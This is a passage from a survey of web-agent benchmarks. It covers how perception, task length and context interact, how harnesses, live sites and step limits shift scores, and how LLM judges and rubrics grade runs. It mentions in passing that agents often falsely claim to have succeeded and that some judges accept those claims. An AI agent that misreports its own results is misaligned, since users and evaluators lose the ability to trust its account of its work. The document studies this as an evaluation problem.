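| Interaction on each page | 84.0% → 66.2% (79%) | 74.9% → 60.2% (80%) | 65.0% → 38.0% (58%) |

Without screenshots, the agent kept a smaller share of its score on harder tasks. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern, keeping 96%, 69% and 53% of its score at the three levels of overall difficulty. The third row seems to show that missing screenshots do more harm when a task crosses more pages, as we would expect if the difficulties of perception and length made each other worse.

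However, tasks that cross more pages are also harder in other ways. The benchmark's rules require a task at overall level 3 to score 3 on at least two dimensions and at least 2 on two others. The average correlation between dimensions is about 0.5, and the correlation between page changes and reasoning is 0.75. Tasks with many page changes probably also contain more charts and pictures, so the agent would do worse on them even if length itself had no effect.

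The last row of the table supports this explanation. The amount of interaction on each page correlates least with the other dimensions, and the share of the score that the agent kept hardly changed between levels 1 and 2, falling only at level 3, which has just 100 tasks. A better comparison would sort tasks by page changes within each level of visual complexity, but the published results sort them by one dimension at a time.

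Even if visual complexity were equal across levels, the falling share wouldn't show that the losses do more than multiply, because a constant percentage loss per turn would also produce it. Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 7.9 turns on tasks at overall level 1, 13.8 at level 2 and 26.9 at level 3. Spread evenly over those turns, the loss from missing screenshots is about 1.0%, 2.0% and 1.9% per turn. The rate doubles between levels 1 and 2, where visual complexity also tends to rise, and then stays flat. At the level 2 rate, the agent would have kept 57% of its score at level 3, and it kept 60%. This is a rough check because the averages include failed runs, but it shows no sign that the losses do more than multiply between levels 2 and 3.

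Removing screenshots multiplied the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) by 0.63 at level 1, 0.35 at level 2 and 0.39 at level 3. By this measure, too, the harm was no greater at level 3 than at level 2.

### When one difficulty eases another

On WebForge, the better perception that screenshots provide often reduced the number of input tokens an agent used over a whole task, even though each screenshot adds tokens to its step. At level 2, Gemini 3 Pro used an average of 307,000 input tokens with screenshots and 412,000 without them, because it needed 13.8 turns instead of 21.6. Gemini 3 Flash used 304,000 with screenshots and 854,000 without. Screenshots didn't always reduce the total, though. At level 3, Gemini 3 Pro used more tokens with screenshots (1,036,000 instead of 875,000), even though it again took fewer turns.

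Poor perception can make a task longer. For example, an agent that can't see the page takes more turns. D2Snap's test found only a small loss without images, but it used single pages, so it couldn't measure extra turns.

Audio and video recordings don't necessarily make tasks harder. In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues found that nearly all the models they ran in one harness did better on audio and video tasks than on tasks with only text and images. They suggest that the actions for requesting transcripts and frames may be part of the reason. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the requests in the audio and video tasks may have been easier.

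Tools can reduce an agent's dependence on what it sees. Here, a tool is a function that replaces a series of clicks. For example, a tool might sort a shop's search results by changing the page's address, so the agent doesn't have to find the sorting menu. In *The Tool Illusion* (2026), Lou, Peng and colleagues tested three agents on two WebArena sites, with and without tools and with and without screenshots. Two of the agents, *WALT* (2025) and SkillWeaver, use tools written by language models, while the third, Hybrid-Agent, calls interfaces that human developers made for the sites. The table shows how the agents' success changed without screenshots.

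| Agent and site | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| WALT, store back office | 52.2% → 46.2% | 57.1% → 50.0% |
| WALT, forum | 47.4% → 37.7% | 39.5% → 36.8% |
| SkillWeaver, store back office | 43.4% → 37.4% | 42.9% → 38.5% |
| SkillWeaver, forum | 31.1% → 26.4% | 30.2% → 28.3% |
| Hybrid-Agent, store back office | 46.7% → 39.6% | 52.7% → 50.5% |
| Hybrid-Agent, forum | 42.5% → 38.7% | 58.5% → 57.5% |

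Removing screenshots lowered scores less with tools in five of the six comparisons, and the average loss fell from 6.2 points to 3.2. WALT's result on the forum is weak evidence for this, because the tools had already lowered its score with screenshots from 47.4% to 39.5%. Hybrid-Agent is a better example, since it scored higher with tools and lost little without screenshots. The two sites have only 182 and 106 tasks, so each of these differences could be chance, but most are in the same direction.

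The tools shifted some of the difficulty to handling long context. They generally raised token use, most of all for Hybrid-Agent, which had to search through an average of 437 tools per site. Hybrid-Agent also took more steps with tools than without them. WALT, which had about eight tools per site, was the only agent that needed fewer steps with tools.

### The experiment that would settle the question

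To find out whether the difficulties make one another worse, researchers would have to vary all three separately and test every combination, an arrangement called a factorial experiment. With two levels of each difficulty, this requires eight versions of every task. Let $V$ be 1 if a necessary fact appears only in a picture and 0 if the text also states it. Let $L$ be 1 for the long version of the task and $C$ be 1 for a full context. The success rate $S$ in the eight versions can then be written as

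$$\ln S = b_0 + b_V V + b_L L + b_C C + b_{VL} VL + b_{VC} VC + b_{LC} LC + b_{VLC} VLC$$

If the losses multiply, the last four coefficients are zero. A negative $b_{VL}$ would mean that pictures and length together do more harm than their separate losses multiplied would predict. When the context is short, $e^{b_{VL}}$ is the ratio $I$ for those two.

The long version of a task should contain the same picture-reading steps as the short one, plus extra steps that need no pictures. Pictures should then reduce successes by the same proportion in both versions, unless length makes them harder to read. Long tasks also fill the context by themselves, so the short versions need enough old, irrelevant pages in the history to match. Those pages should come before the task begins, because when Chung and colleagues inserted unrelated tasks halfway through, they also changed the page on which the agent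 resumed. The agent also needs plenty of steps, or it will fail some tasks only because it reaches the limit.

Such an experiment would need many runs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the true score with both difficulties is 22.5% instead of the 30% that multiplication predicts. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 550 independent runs in each of the four conditions, and the full design has eight conditions. Lou and colleagues had at most 182 tasks per condition, which is enough to detect a large interaction but not a moderate one.

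No published study appears to have varied all three difficulties in combination on web tasks, though several have varied or measured some of them. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents in engineering software and changed the accessibility information, the screenshot resolution and the length of the history, but only one at a time. *ProSoftArena* (2026) varied the length of GPT-5's history in two programs. A longer history helped considerably in R, which is run by typed commands, but only modestly in the design program SolidWorks, where the screen changes so fast that old coordinates become useless. This suggests that the value of history depends on how visual the task is, but the two programs differ in many other ways. CAP, the benchmark of complex controls, counts the visual and action demands in each task but does not vary them separately.

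Some tools for varying these difficulties separately already exist. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built imitation sites where a setting can, for instance, replace a pop-up calendar with a typed date field while the request and the success check stay the same. Of their 87 variant tasks, 82 change exactly one control. They haven't yet reported how much success differs between the variants. Yuan and colleagues' generator also lets users set the level of a chosen dimension, so it could produce visually simple tasks that cross many pages and visually complex ones that cross few.

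Existing data could provide a first answer without new runs. Koh and colleagues rated every VisualWebArena task for the number of actions a person would need and for visual difficulty. *AdaptAgent* (2024) used both ratings but reported results for each separately, and *WALT* likewise found more failures as either visual or reasoning difficulty rose. Sorting a current agent's results by both ratings would show whether success rates fall more with visual difficulty when tasks are also long, although the tasks in each group would still differ in other ways.

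## How the test set-up changes the score

The designers of a web benchmark choose its sites, tasks, limits and harness, and any of these choices can change the score by tens of points. WebArena-Pro, for example, has 300 test tasks and 100 easier tasks for development. Kerboua and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.0% of the development tasks and 29.3% of the test tasks in the same harness.

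### Live sites and private copies

A live test sends the agent to real public websites, while a self-hosted test gives it copies that the testers run themselves. Testers can reset a copy, inspect its database after a run and let an agent place orders that nobody has to pay for. They can also repeat the test a year later on exactly the same pages. But copies take a lot of work to build and are simpler than the originals. For WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues adapted nine applications from open-source software and made the other 11 with AI assistance. Each application imitates how people use a well-known service but lacks some of its features.

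*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features that copies of websites often lack, including advanced date pickers, pages that load more items as the user scrolls, and content embedded from other sites. Live sites have all of these features, but testers can't stop the sites from changing. Testers also can't let an agent use a real shop's checkout, so in most live tests agents only look things up.

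*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the checkout problem. It has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A person first completes each task while software records the network request that would make it final. When an agent later triggers a matching request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. An agent could therefore shop for our headphones on a real site, with everything up to "Place order" working as usual.

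The block worked in every human reference run. But it requires a single request that commits the whole task, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps. They also left out sites that require a code sent to a phone. The test also can't show what an agent does after ordering, because the shop never confirms the order.

### Tasks that expire

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded tasks, shows how quickly tasks on live websites go out of date. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues revisited the websites for *WebCanvas* (2024) and found that 96 of 780 sampled tasks, or 12%, no longer worked. They had excluded tasks that mentioned particular dates, so the rate for the whole collection was probably higher. About a year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and found that 47% were invalid or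 had an outdated recorded solution.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some tasks with an outdated solution could still be completed by another route. Pan and colleagues give a third figure that covers both kinds of decay. They repaired the 542 tasks they had kept and watched them for three months. In that time seven expired and the recorded route changed for another 11, which is 3.3% of the total. If that rate continued, the share needing repair after a year would be

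$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^4 \approx 0.13$$

and after two years it would be about 24%. Xue and colleagues found twice that, perhaps because their sample was less carefully filtered.

If testers leave expired tasks in, every agent's score falls over time, and a 2026 result can't be compared with one from 2024. If they replace the tasks, the comparison depends on how closely the new ones match the old in difficulty. Online-Mind2Web and *WebRetriever* both promise replacements of similar difficulty.

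A live site can also differ between two runs on the same day if the agent connects from different countries. Pan and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5 agent on the same 104 tasks using servers in several countries. It completed 16.5% from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. They don't explain the difference, and the gap between the American and British results is only about eight tasks. But Akkil and colleagues point out that site layouts vary by region. The sports site ESPN, for instance, may omit ice hockey from its home page in some countries, and European law can require a consent banner that American visitors don't see.

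### Blocked agents and leftover orders

Many live sites try to block bots, and testers handle blocked pages differently. The developers of Agent-E, the text-only agent, counted a blocked page as a failure. Xue and colleagues dropped sites with strong protection from their benchmark. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and then hand control back to the agent. The same agent could therefore fail a task in one test, get help with it in another and never be given it in a third.

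Whether a benchmark should include protected sites depends on what it is meant to measure. Without them, it measures how well an agent could use the web if websites allowed it. ClawBench keeps many of them, so its results are closer to what a customer would get today. Zhang and colleagues found that in some failed runs, the agent spent much of its time repeatedly trying to get past these sites' protections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in its successful runs and 120 in its failed ones.

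Copies of websites don't block agents, but they can keep changes made during earlier tasks. Kerboua and colleagues note that WebArena, VisualWebArena and WebChoreArena don't reset their sites between tasks. Suppose one task is to buy headphones and the next asks when the user last placed an order. The stored answer comes from the original data, so if the agent bought the headphones and then reads the page correctly, its answer is marked wrong. The score then depends on the order of the tasks and on how well the agent did on earlier ones. Running several tasks at once on one copy causes the same problem. WebArena-Pro avoids this by running each task on its own copy.

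### Six designs of one site

Using a fixed copy of a website makes a test repeatable, but the result may hold only for that version of the site. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web, with the same data and requests in every design. The oldest designs sometimes put the search box at the bottom of the page, while the design based on today's web adds pop-up adverts and uses icons in place of words.

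They tested small open-weight models, averaging three runs on roughly 100 test tasks per design. People completed 97.1% of the tasks.

| Model and input | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (today's) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Set-of-Mark | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tree | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
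| The same, trained on design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| The same, trained on designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The first model's score varied by 8 points between designs when it was given text, and by 19 when it was given labelled screenshots. A tester who had built only the second design would have concluded that the model could barely use pictures. The pages' code changed less over the years than their appearance did. An agent that works from screenshots may also have to scroll to find a search box at the bottom of a page.

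Training on one design hardly helped even on that design, and it halved the score on today's design. Training on five designs raised the score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. So if an agent trained on a self-hosted benchmark's own pages, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well the agent will do on other sites. All these models are far weaker than the leading ones, though, and stronger models may cope much better with an unfamiliar layout.

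### One benchmark, many procedures

WebVoyager became the test that companies quoted when they launched an agent. Akkil and colleagues had two people audit every task and compared how different teams had run the benchmark. These are some of the results they collected:

| Agent | Tasks counted | Who graded the runs | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | All 643 | One person | 73% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A program | 85.8% |
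| Operator (OpenAI) | Removed an unstated number | Not stated | 87% |
| Browser-Use | 588 | A program, then people for some runs | 89% |
| Project Mariner (Google DeepMind), searching several routes | Removed an unstated number | Three people per task | 90.5% |

The developers of Browser-Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. If all 55 had been kept and counted as failures, the agent's score would have been about 81% instead of 89%. The developers also rechecked the runs that their program had marked as failed or unclear, but not those it had marked as successful, so corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern's developers rewrote some tasks. One asked for a cookie recipe with five stars, and their version accepts 4.5, so the agent doesn't have to search through many pages of results.

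More than 75 of the tasks mention fixed dates that have now passed, so every team has to rewrite them with new dates. A date eight months ahead may take eight clicks in a calendar, while a date next week takes none.

Akkil and colleagues' version has 535 tasks. It sets dates a fixed number of days ahead, names the website the agent must use, and allows a second attempt only when something outside the agent went wrong. They also removed questions that a model could probably answer from memory, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They estimate that about 15% of the original tasks were of this kind.

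On this version, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site and 35% of those on Booking.com. The new tasks are also harder, and an answer from the wrong site now counts as a failure, so bad procedure can't explain all of the 18-point drop. Emergence AI, where most of these researchers work, also built Agent-E, so it had a stake in rival agents' scores. Still, the differences in the table are documented. The top four scores are within five points of one another, and the tasks Browser-Use removed were alone worth more than that.

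### From 90% to 30%

Xue and colleagues had shown a larger drop a year earlier. They built Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks on 136 live websites, mixing surviving Mind2Web tasks with rewritten and new ones, and had people grade six agents. Browser-Use, which scored 89% on WebVoyager, completed 30.0% of the tasks. Operator completed 61.3%, and Anthropic's computer-use tool with Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. SeeAct, the two-stage agent from early 2024, completed 30.7%, so by this measure several newer agents were no better than one built about a year before them.

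To find out why WebVoyager was so much easier, the team wrote a deliberately simple agent. It searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer, but did nothing else on the site. This agent solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web, which means about half of WebVoyager hardly tested whether an agent could use a website.

Harder tasks are only part of the explanation. Xue and colleagues started every agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google, which agents on WebVoyager could use as a shortcut. The graders also differed. Browser-Use's 89% came from an automatic grader that often accepted false claims of success.

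Agents' scores were also closer on WebVoyager, the easier test. Operator and Browser-Use were two points apart there and 31 points apart on Online-Mind2Web. Operator was better at using a site's own filters and at going back to check them, skills an agent seldom needs when it can get the answer from a search engine. Even so, wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors.

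These scores date from April 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old. The low averages came from longer tasks. Even then, Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, those that took a person five steps or fewer.

### Budgets, clocks and instructions

A step limit can lower scores, as Odysseys showed. Kerboua and colleagues used GenericAgent, the standard research harness, for eight of their main runs, and many agents in it used up the 50 actions that WebArena-Pro allows. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 25.3%, failing 224 of the 300 tasks, and it hit the limit on 155 of those failures. With unlimited steps, it could have scored anywhere from 25.3% to 77%, the score if it had completed all 155. The published results aren't enough to narrow that range.

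Pan and colleagues instead set a separate step limit for each task, stopping an agent after 1.5 times as many steps as a person had taken. This penalises exploration. When Operator succeeded on Online-Mind2Web, it took on average 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, so this rule would have cut off many of its successes.

ClawBench ends each run after 30 minutes. GLM-5 ran out of time on 69 of the 153 tasks, which may partly reflect how quickly a server returned the model's answers. GPT-5.4 often stopped too early instead. It made an average of only 13 tool calls, ended 85 runs itself and completed 6.5% of the tasks. It sometimes stopped early on Odysseys too, yet it completed most of the easy tasks there. Its ClawBench score probably depends more on when it stops in this harness than on whether it can fill in a form.

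The score also depends on the form of the observation, as GPT-5.1's gain from reading HTML on WorkArena showed, and on the instructions and the definition of the task. *WebRetriever* has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, and some come with a short manual for the site. Adding manuals to tasks that lacked them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 40.9% to 49.2%. On another 100 tasks, the same agent reached the right page 43% of the time but both reached it and extracted the right information only 21% of the time, so scoring only the page would have roughly doubled its success rate.

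### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest comparison of harnesses in WebArena-Pro involves Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using transcripts and still images instead of sound and video, it completed 29.3% of the 300 tasks in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode, a harness designed for writing software. The difference of 56 tasks is too large to be due to chance. The main results give its GenericAgent score as 30.3%, but that is from a run in which it received sound and video directly.

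| | GenericAgent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Accessibility tree and numbered screenshot at each step | Page description, screenshot or text search on request |
| Length limit | 40,000 tokens per step | No such cap |
| Budget | 50 browser actions | 50 browser actions |
| Other tools | None | Command line, local files, helper agents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 48.0% |

The token cap is the only obvious restriction in the table, but it may not explain the score. Accessibility trees on WorkArena averaged about 6,700 tokens, and if WebArena-Pro's pages are similar, nearly all of them would fit within 40,000. The cap could still leave too little room for the history of earlier steps.

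The extra tools are at least as likely a cause. Gemini ran 1,126 commands on the command line over the 300 tasks, almost four per task, and could use them to count, sort or keep notes outside its context. OpenCode also has a form-filling tool that can complete several fields in one call, which would let an agent do more within 50 actions. Gemini could also search a page for a word instead of reading all of it. About a third of its failures in OpenCode reached the step limit, compared with more than half of all failures in GenericAgent.

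Kerboua and colleagues changed all of this and the prompts at once, and they warn against attributing such a gap to the harness design alone or the model alone. Separating the causes would require more runs of OpenCode with a 40,000-token cap, OpenCode without the command line, and GenericAgent with 100 steps.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 25.3% in GenericAgent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of that 37-point difference must come from the better model, but Gemini gained 19 points without any change of model. Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, matched Gemini's 30.3% in GenericAgent, but nobody ran it in OpenCode, so we don't know whether it would match Gemini there too.

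Some newer tests make the harness part of the result. WildClawBench publishes one ranking that compares models in a single harness and another that compares four harnesses running the same model on the same 60 tasks. ClawBench's public leaderboard accepts runs in two harnesses and now has a second set of 130 tasks, so a "ClawBench score" means little without the names of the harness and the task set.

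### Current standings

| Test and date | Sites | Best agent and harness | Limits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro, November 2026 | 20 self-hosted | GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex; Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 50 browser actions | 62.3% |
| *WebRetriever*, July 2026 | 800 live | Gemini 2.5 Pro in computer-use mode | No search engines | 37.1% for reaching the page, 21.0% for the whole task |
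| ClawBench, April 2026 | 144 live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 30 minutes | 33.3% |

The two leaders on WebArena-Pro completed 187 tasks each, effectively tied with Kimi 3.1 Pro in OpenCode, which completed 182. The cost differed more, at $166 for a full run with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and $386 with Claude Code.

The scores in the other two rows partly reflect the age of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 have come out since April. The winner of the WebRetriever Challenge scored higher, though the competition may not have used the same tasks or grading. ClawBench's ranking is also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues could afford few repeats of a live run, which costs about $1,150 for Sonnet. Sonnet leads second-placed Qwen 3.5 by 11 tasks.

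ClawBench has 153 tasks, 68 of which no model completed. With six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation but stopped without pressing the button. Some of this may come from training that makes models cautious about irreversible actions. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, although a user who wanted to approve each purchase would want the agent to stop there.

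Of the older tests, WebVoyager is the closest to its maximum score. Reported scores reach 90.5%, and a search engine can answer so many of the tasks that the test can no longer distinguish between good agents. The best agent has caught up with the human testers on WebArena but is still well behind them on VisualWebArena.

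## How a finished run is graded

Once a run ends, the tester has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Suppose the user asked, "Buy red wireless headphones for under 50 dollars including delivery, and tell me the total." In a correct run, the agent finds the Tempo pair at 42.50 dollars, picks red, chooses free delivery instead of the nine-dollar courier, places the order and reports a total of 42.50 dollars.

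A grader that reads the record of this run faces the same three difficulties as the agent. If the shop shows the colour only in a photograph, the grader has to read images. Because the delivery choice appears on one page in the middle of the run, the grader has to follow the whole sequence. The record may also be too long for the grader's context window. Runs by OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, according to Xue and colleagues. Checking only the final answer or the shop's database avoids these difficulties but causes other mistakes.

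### Answers, databases and required steps

The simplest check compares the agent's final message with a reference answer, here 42.50. It passes an agent that copied the price from the product page without ordering anything, and it may fail one that did everything right but wrote "forty-two dollars fifty". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on WebArena, where the agent had to find which of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

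A program can instead open the newest order in the shop's database and check the product, colour and total. False claims in the agent's message don't affect this check. But if the test designer listed only the Tempo pair as correct, the program fails an agent that bought another red pair for 45 dollars. If it checks only for the headphones, it passes an agent that also bought an unwanted carrying case. It can also give credit for an order left over from an earlier task. An audit in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found six successes caused by leftover changes on a site, though none among 37 WebArena runs. Testers also can't query a real shop's database.

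Pan and colleagues designed WebCanvas for live sites. Annotators mark the steps a correct run should include, such as reaching a certain address or using a certain page element, and a program checks for each one. For the headphones, the steps might be selecting the "red" filter, selecting the free-delivery option and reaching the confirmation page. An agent that typed "red wireless headphones" into the search box would fail for skipping the filter, even if it bought the right pair. Xue and colleagues add that such checks depend on careful annotators and stop working when a site changes its addresses.

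Checking the steps an agent took can also pass a run that didn't complete the task. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected version of WebArena, describes an agent that had to retrieve some data but only opened the page containing it. The original benchmark passed the run because it checked only whether the agent had reached that page.

### WebJudge

A judge is a language model that decides whether a run succeeded. It can accept any valid route and wording, and it works on live sites. But early judges handled long runs badly. Autonomous Evaluation looked only at the final screenshot, which for our task might show an order number but neither the colour nor the delivery charge. WebVoyager's judge received all the screenshots, which overloaded it on long runs, and it often accepted an agent's false claim of success. On longer Operator runs, both judges' verdicts matched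 human verdicts much less often.

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep the important middle of a run without sending everything to the model at once. It has three steps:

1. A model reads the request and lists the key requirements: wireless, red, under 50 dollars with delivery, and a completed order.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that reach a set threshold, such as the photograph, the delivery page and the confirmation, and drops the rest.
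3. The model receives the request, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because these messages often contain false claims. It could therefore pass an agent that bought the right headphones but told the user the wrong total.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with people about runs on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks. The figures are averages over six agents, or five for WebVoyager's judge, which needs a final message that SeeAct doesn't produce.

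| Judge | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

WebJudge calls a model separately for every screenshot, which is expensive for long runs, so Xue and colleagues trained a small model to do the second step. This version agreed with people 87.0% of the time and needed only two calls to a large model per run.

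These agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Four of the six agents completed only about 30% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people on about 70% of those agents' runs.

A judge can also get an agent's score nearly right while misjudging many runs. People passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs, and WebJudge with o4-mini passed 175, a difference of only three points. But the two agreed on only 83.7% of the runs, so WebJudge must have wrongly failed about 29 and wrongly passed about 20. Because these errors mostly cancelled out, the score is good enough for a rough ranking of agents, but the misjudged runs are a problem for a developer who wants to study the failures or train a model on the successes.

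### Newer judges and BrowserArena

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports lower agreement between models and people, but for comparing two agents rather than passing or failing one. Users of its site submit a task, watch two agents attempt it, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. On 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o made the same choice as the user 68% of the time and o4-mini 58% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third of the votes, compared with half for a pass-or-fail decision.

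People also often disagreed with each other. When a new group voted on the same 25 tasks, its majority matched the original user's vote 63.2% of the time. Most of the mismatches arose because people used "tie" differently. GPT-4o matched the original users slightly more often than the new group did, although Anupam and colleagues conclude that there is a sizable gap between models and people.

When grading runs, GPT-4o agreed with users 79% of the time if it read only the text record, 68% if it also received animated screenshots, and 48% if it received only the screenshots. The screenshots seem to have made its grading worse, although the gap between 79% and 68% is only about three tasks and GPT-4o is now an old model.

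Wrong passes matter most when agents are weak. If an agent truly completes a share $s$ of its tasks, and the judge passes every success and also a share $f$ of the failures, the reported score is

$$s + (1 - s)\,f$$

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that WebVoyager's judge passes at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge passes at least 22%. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks would then appear to complete at least 61% under WebVoyager's judge and at least 45% under WebJudge. This helps explain why Browser-Use scored so much lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager.

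In its developers' tests, a judge called the Universal Verifier passed only 1% to 8% of failed runs and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. It writes a list of criteria from the request before it sees the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, such as the product photograph for the colour and the checkout page for the delivery charge. It scores the run against the list with and without the screenshots to expose claims that the images don't support. Finally, it looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty.

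The Universal Verifier also gives two results, one for the agent's actions and one for the outcome. An agent that finds the right headphones but is blocked by a login wall gets full marks for its actions, but the task counts as a failure because the user has no headphones. Rosset and colleagues credit the improvement to these design choices. However, their judge also runs on GPT-5.2, while the standard versions of the other two use o4-mini and GPT-4o, so the stronger model may explain part of the improvement.

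Another recent approach, used in *VeriCUA* (2026), lets the grader inspect the application before it decides what to check. For our task, such a grader could open the shop's order history. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA's grader judged 90.5% of runs correctly and marked 7.7% of failed runs as successes, compared with 78.4% and 15.4% for an ordinary judge. When it was allowed to withhold a verdict, it judged 82% of the runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts were correct. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works as well on websites.

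### Rubrics with dependent items

A rubric divides a task into items that a grader checks one by one. WebArena-Pro and CAP both use rubrics in which some items depend on others. Here is a rubric for our task in the style of WebArena-Pro:

1. The agent opened the product page of a red wireless pair.
2. The shop has an order for a red wireless pair. (Depends on item 1.)
3. The order costs less than 50 dollars with delivery. (Depends on item 2.)
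4. The agent reported the correct total. (Depends on item 2.)

In Kerboua and colleagues' scheme, an item fails automatically if an item it depends on has failed. The partial score is the share of items passed:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if item $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the agent opens the red pair's page but orders it in black, for 42.50 dollars, and reports the total correctly. Item 2 fails and brings down items 3 and 4, so the agent scores 0.25 instead of 0.75. The success rate doesn't change, because success requires every item anyway. But an agent that ordered the right pair straight from the results page would score zero, because it skipped the product page in item 1.

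Each item can have up to three kinds of grader. The first checks the database or looks for exact text in the answer, the second matches patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took, and the third is a judge. When the expected result is exact, such as a name, the database or text check decides alone. Otherwise, the item passes as soon as any grader accepts it. This allows correct solutions that the designers didn't foresee to pass, but each extra grader is another chance for a wrong solution to pass.

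The judge, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with people on 89.5% of items across 300 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.6 did only slightly better, at 90.5% and 90.6%. Grading a full test of a coding agent with Qwen costs less than $4. These agreement rates are for single items and aren't comparable with WebJudge's, which are for whole runs. The runs had about 2.6 items each, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would agree with people on every item in about 75% of runs.

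In CAP, a language model writes a grading program for each task and arranges the items in a tree. It marks some items as critical. The score of a branch $v$ is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical item under } v \text{ scores below 1} \\ \text{the average of the other items} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A branch with only critical items scores 1 if they all pass. If "the headphones are red" is critical, an agent that chose black headphones scores 0 for that branch, even if it got the price and delivery right.

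Xu and colleagues' judge checks the agent's final response and opens the web pages it cites, so an agent that guessed the answer should fail. But the judge also fails agents that forget to report a detail, and it may find a different price if the page has changed since the run.

Rosset and colleagues argue for the opposite design, in which items don't overlap and an early mistake loses points only once. They also found that models often invent requirements the user never stated, which is a risk for any model-written rubric. By their estimate, better rubrics produced about half of the Universal Verifier's gain in agreement with people. Dependent items make sense when later work is worthless without earlier work, as when an agent gives the correct total for the wrong headphones. Independent items are more useful to a developer because they show which parts of the task failed, for example that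 the agent chose the wrong colour but handled the price correctly.

### Successes marked as failures

To measure how often benchmarks grade runs incorrectly, Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

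| Benchmark | Runs marked as failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. The grader rejected successful work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. On AssistantBench, for example, an agent looking for a place to eat got a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Without OSWorld's desktop tasks, the overall error rate is 14.0% (13 of 93 runs).

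The samples are small, and deciding whether a verdict was wrong takes judgement. On the 104 runs that every reviewer checked, Claude called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, the lowest share, and one of the human groups called 20.2% wrong, the highest. Screenshots helped here, unlike in BrowserArena. GPT-5.5 found 14 wrongly rejected runs with screenshots and 8 without them, while Claude found 10 with them and 6 without.

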